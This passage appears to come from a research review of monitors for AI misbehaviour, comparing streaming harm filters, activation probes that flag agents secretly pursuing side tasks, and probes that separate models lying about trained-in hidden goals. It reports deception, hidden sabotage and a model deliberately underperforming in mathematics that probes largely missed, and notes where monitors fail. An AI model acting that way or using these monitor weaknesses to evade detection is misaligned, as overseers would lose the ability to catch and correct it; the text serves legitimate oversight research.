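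Training labels can make this worse. Most datasets label only whole responses as harmful or not, and a simple way to train a token-by-token filter is to label every token of a harmful response "harmful". The filter then learns to treat harmless opening sentences as dangerous. When Wei and colleagues trained their own filter this way, it raised false alarms on 137 of 467 harmless responses and missed 10 of 533 harmful ones. They then adjusted the labels during training so that tokens counted as less harmful if they came before the filter's estimate of risk had risen. False alarms fell to 38, but misses rose to 31.

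For one harmful response tracked during training, the average label in the opening quarter fell from 1 to 0.06. By then the filter assigned nearly all of that response's risk to the text after the opening, so the early alarms on FineHarm don't establish that harmful text in general triggers alarms early.

The filter checks each token before releasing it, which lengthened the response time by 12% in one test. Wei and colleagues point out that their main score does not depend on when an alarm comes, so a filter that catches a response at the third token scores the same as one that catches it at the last.

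### Probes for sabotage after it begins

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the ideal measurement in one respect, because it reports power at a 1% false alarm rate. It studies AI agents that carry out a task in many steps. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task, and a language model marked the first step in which the agent did so as the onset. That step and all later ones count as misbehaviour. Earlier steps, and every step of the honest runs, count as acceptable.

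Their monitors are probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. After each tool call, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and run the agent's model on the replies "Yes" and "No". The suspicion score is the difference between the probe's readings for the two replies.

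The tests covered 700 runs in SHADE-Arena and 3,140 in a second set of environments, BashArena. On each of the three largest models, the best probe caught more steps after the onset than a language model that read the agent's actions. The advantage was largest for Qwen3.5-397B, where the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. The two kinds of monitor were much closer on AUROC, with the best probes reaching 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and the best text monitors 0.977. AUROC averages over a range of thresholds, but a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare uses only one end of that range.

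Probes that read more tokens did clearly better on only one of the larger models. Two of the four designs read only the last token of the reply, and the other two read the whole final question and reply. On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four were within 0.05 of one another. On Kimi K3, the two designs that read more tokens reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the single-token designs. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family.

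Even the wide designs read only a short exchange, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a monitor reads more of the agent's work. The agent's model has already processed the earlier steps, and its activations at the reply can summarise them. A probe on one token may therefore use evidence from the entire run, which would explain why reading a few dozen more tokens usually added little.

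The false alarm rate is per step. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 30 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one. The researchers also set the threshold on the same steps they used to measure power, so results on new runs could be somewhat worse. In BashArena, long runs caused the general question to produce too many false positives, so the researchers replaced it with one that asks about "a hidden side task".

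Pooling the steps after the onset hides the effect of length. If a probe catches 50% of these steps, it might be catching a random half of the steps in every run, and then only about 3% of runs would go undetected for five steps. Or it might be catching every step in half of the runs and none in the rest, and then half of the runs would go undetected at any length. In one run that the paper plots, the score crosses the threshold at the onset. Reporting power at one, two and five steps after the onset, averaged over runs, would show whether this is typical.

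### Identical denials from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case much like the two identical reports described earlier. Two models denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying, because other researchers had trained it to pursue that goal, and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, but a probe on the models' activations told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 3%.

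The evidence here came from the second observation, the activations, and a short reply was enough.

The probes' AUROC varied across eight models with hidden goals. It was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, but 0.63 on one whose hidden goal was to underperform deliberately in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this model may not believe it has the goal until it sees an example of the behaviour. They kept only lies that a monitor reading the reasoning had flagged, so the probes may do worse on lies that leave no sign there.

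### Steady evidence or a few telltale lines

The streaming filter's results are the closest of these to a curve of misses against length. The filter reportedly caught about 50% of harmful responses in the first tenth of the text and just over 80% in the first three tenths. If a harmful response had the same chance of being stopped at every point, and the average stop came after 18% of the text, those figures would be 43% and 81%. This pattern resembles that of the checker with decisive marks, which can appear anywhere and need little support from the rest of the text. A checker that relied on many weak clues would raise few alarms at first, and then the number would rise rapidly.

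The match no longer holds at the end, where a constant chance of an alarm would leave only 0.4% of harmful responses undetected, but the filters missed 2% to 5%. Some responses are evidently much harder to detect than others, so the curve flattens, though we can't tell from these figures whether it reaches a floor.

The reasoning studies also suggest that detection depends on individual revealing lines. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model hiding its knowledge writes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." One such line is enough to show the misbehaviour, and longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to write one. Astra's empty reasoning contains no such line, and its plausible justifications for answers influenced by a patient's opinion can run for pages without one. However, the score might also rise with length because evidence accumulates steadily, and a plot of averages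 over different runs can't distinguish the two explanations.

The gain from repeated follow-up questions is the best sign in these studies that evidence accumulates gradually, because each round added to the evidence from the same original output. But the gain may have come only from giving the model another chance to admit what it did. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by cutting existing reasoning at fixed lengths and running the same monitor on each piece, with false alarms held at 1%. The model would not need to generate any new text.
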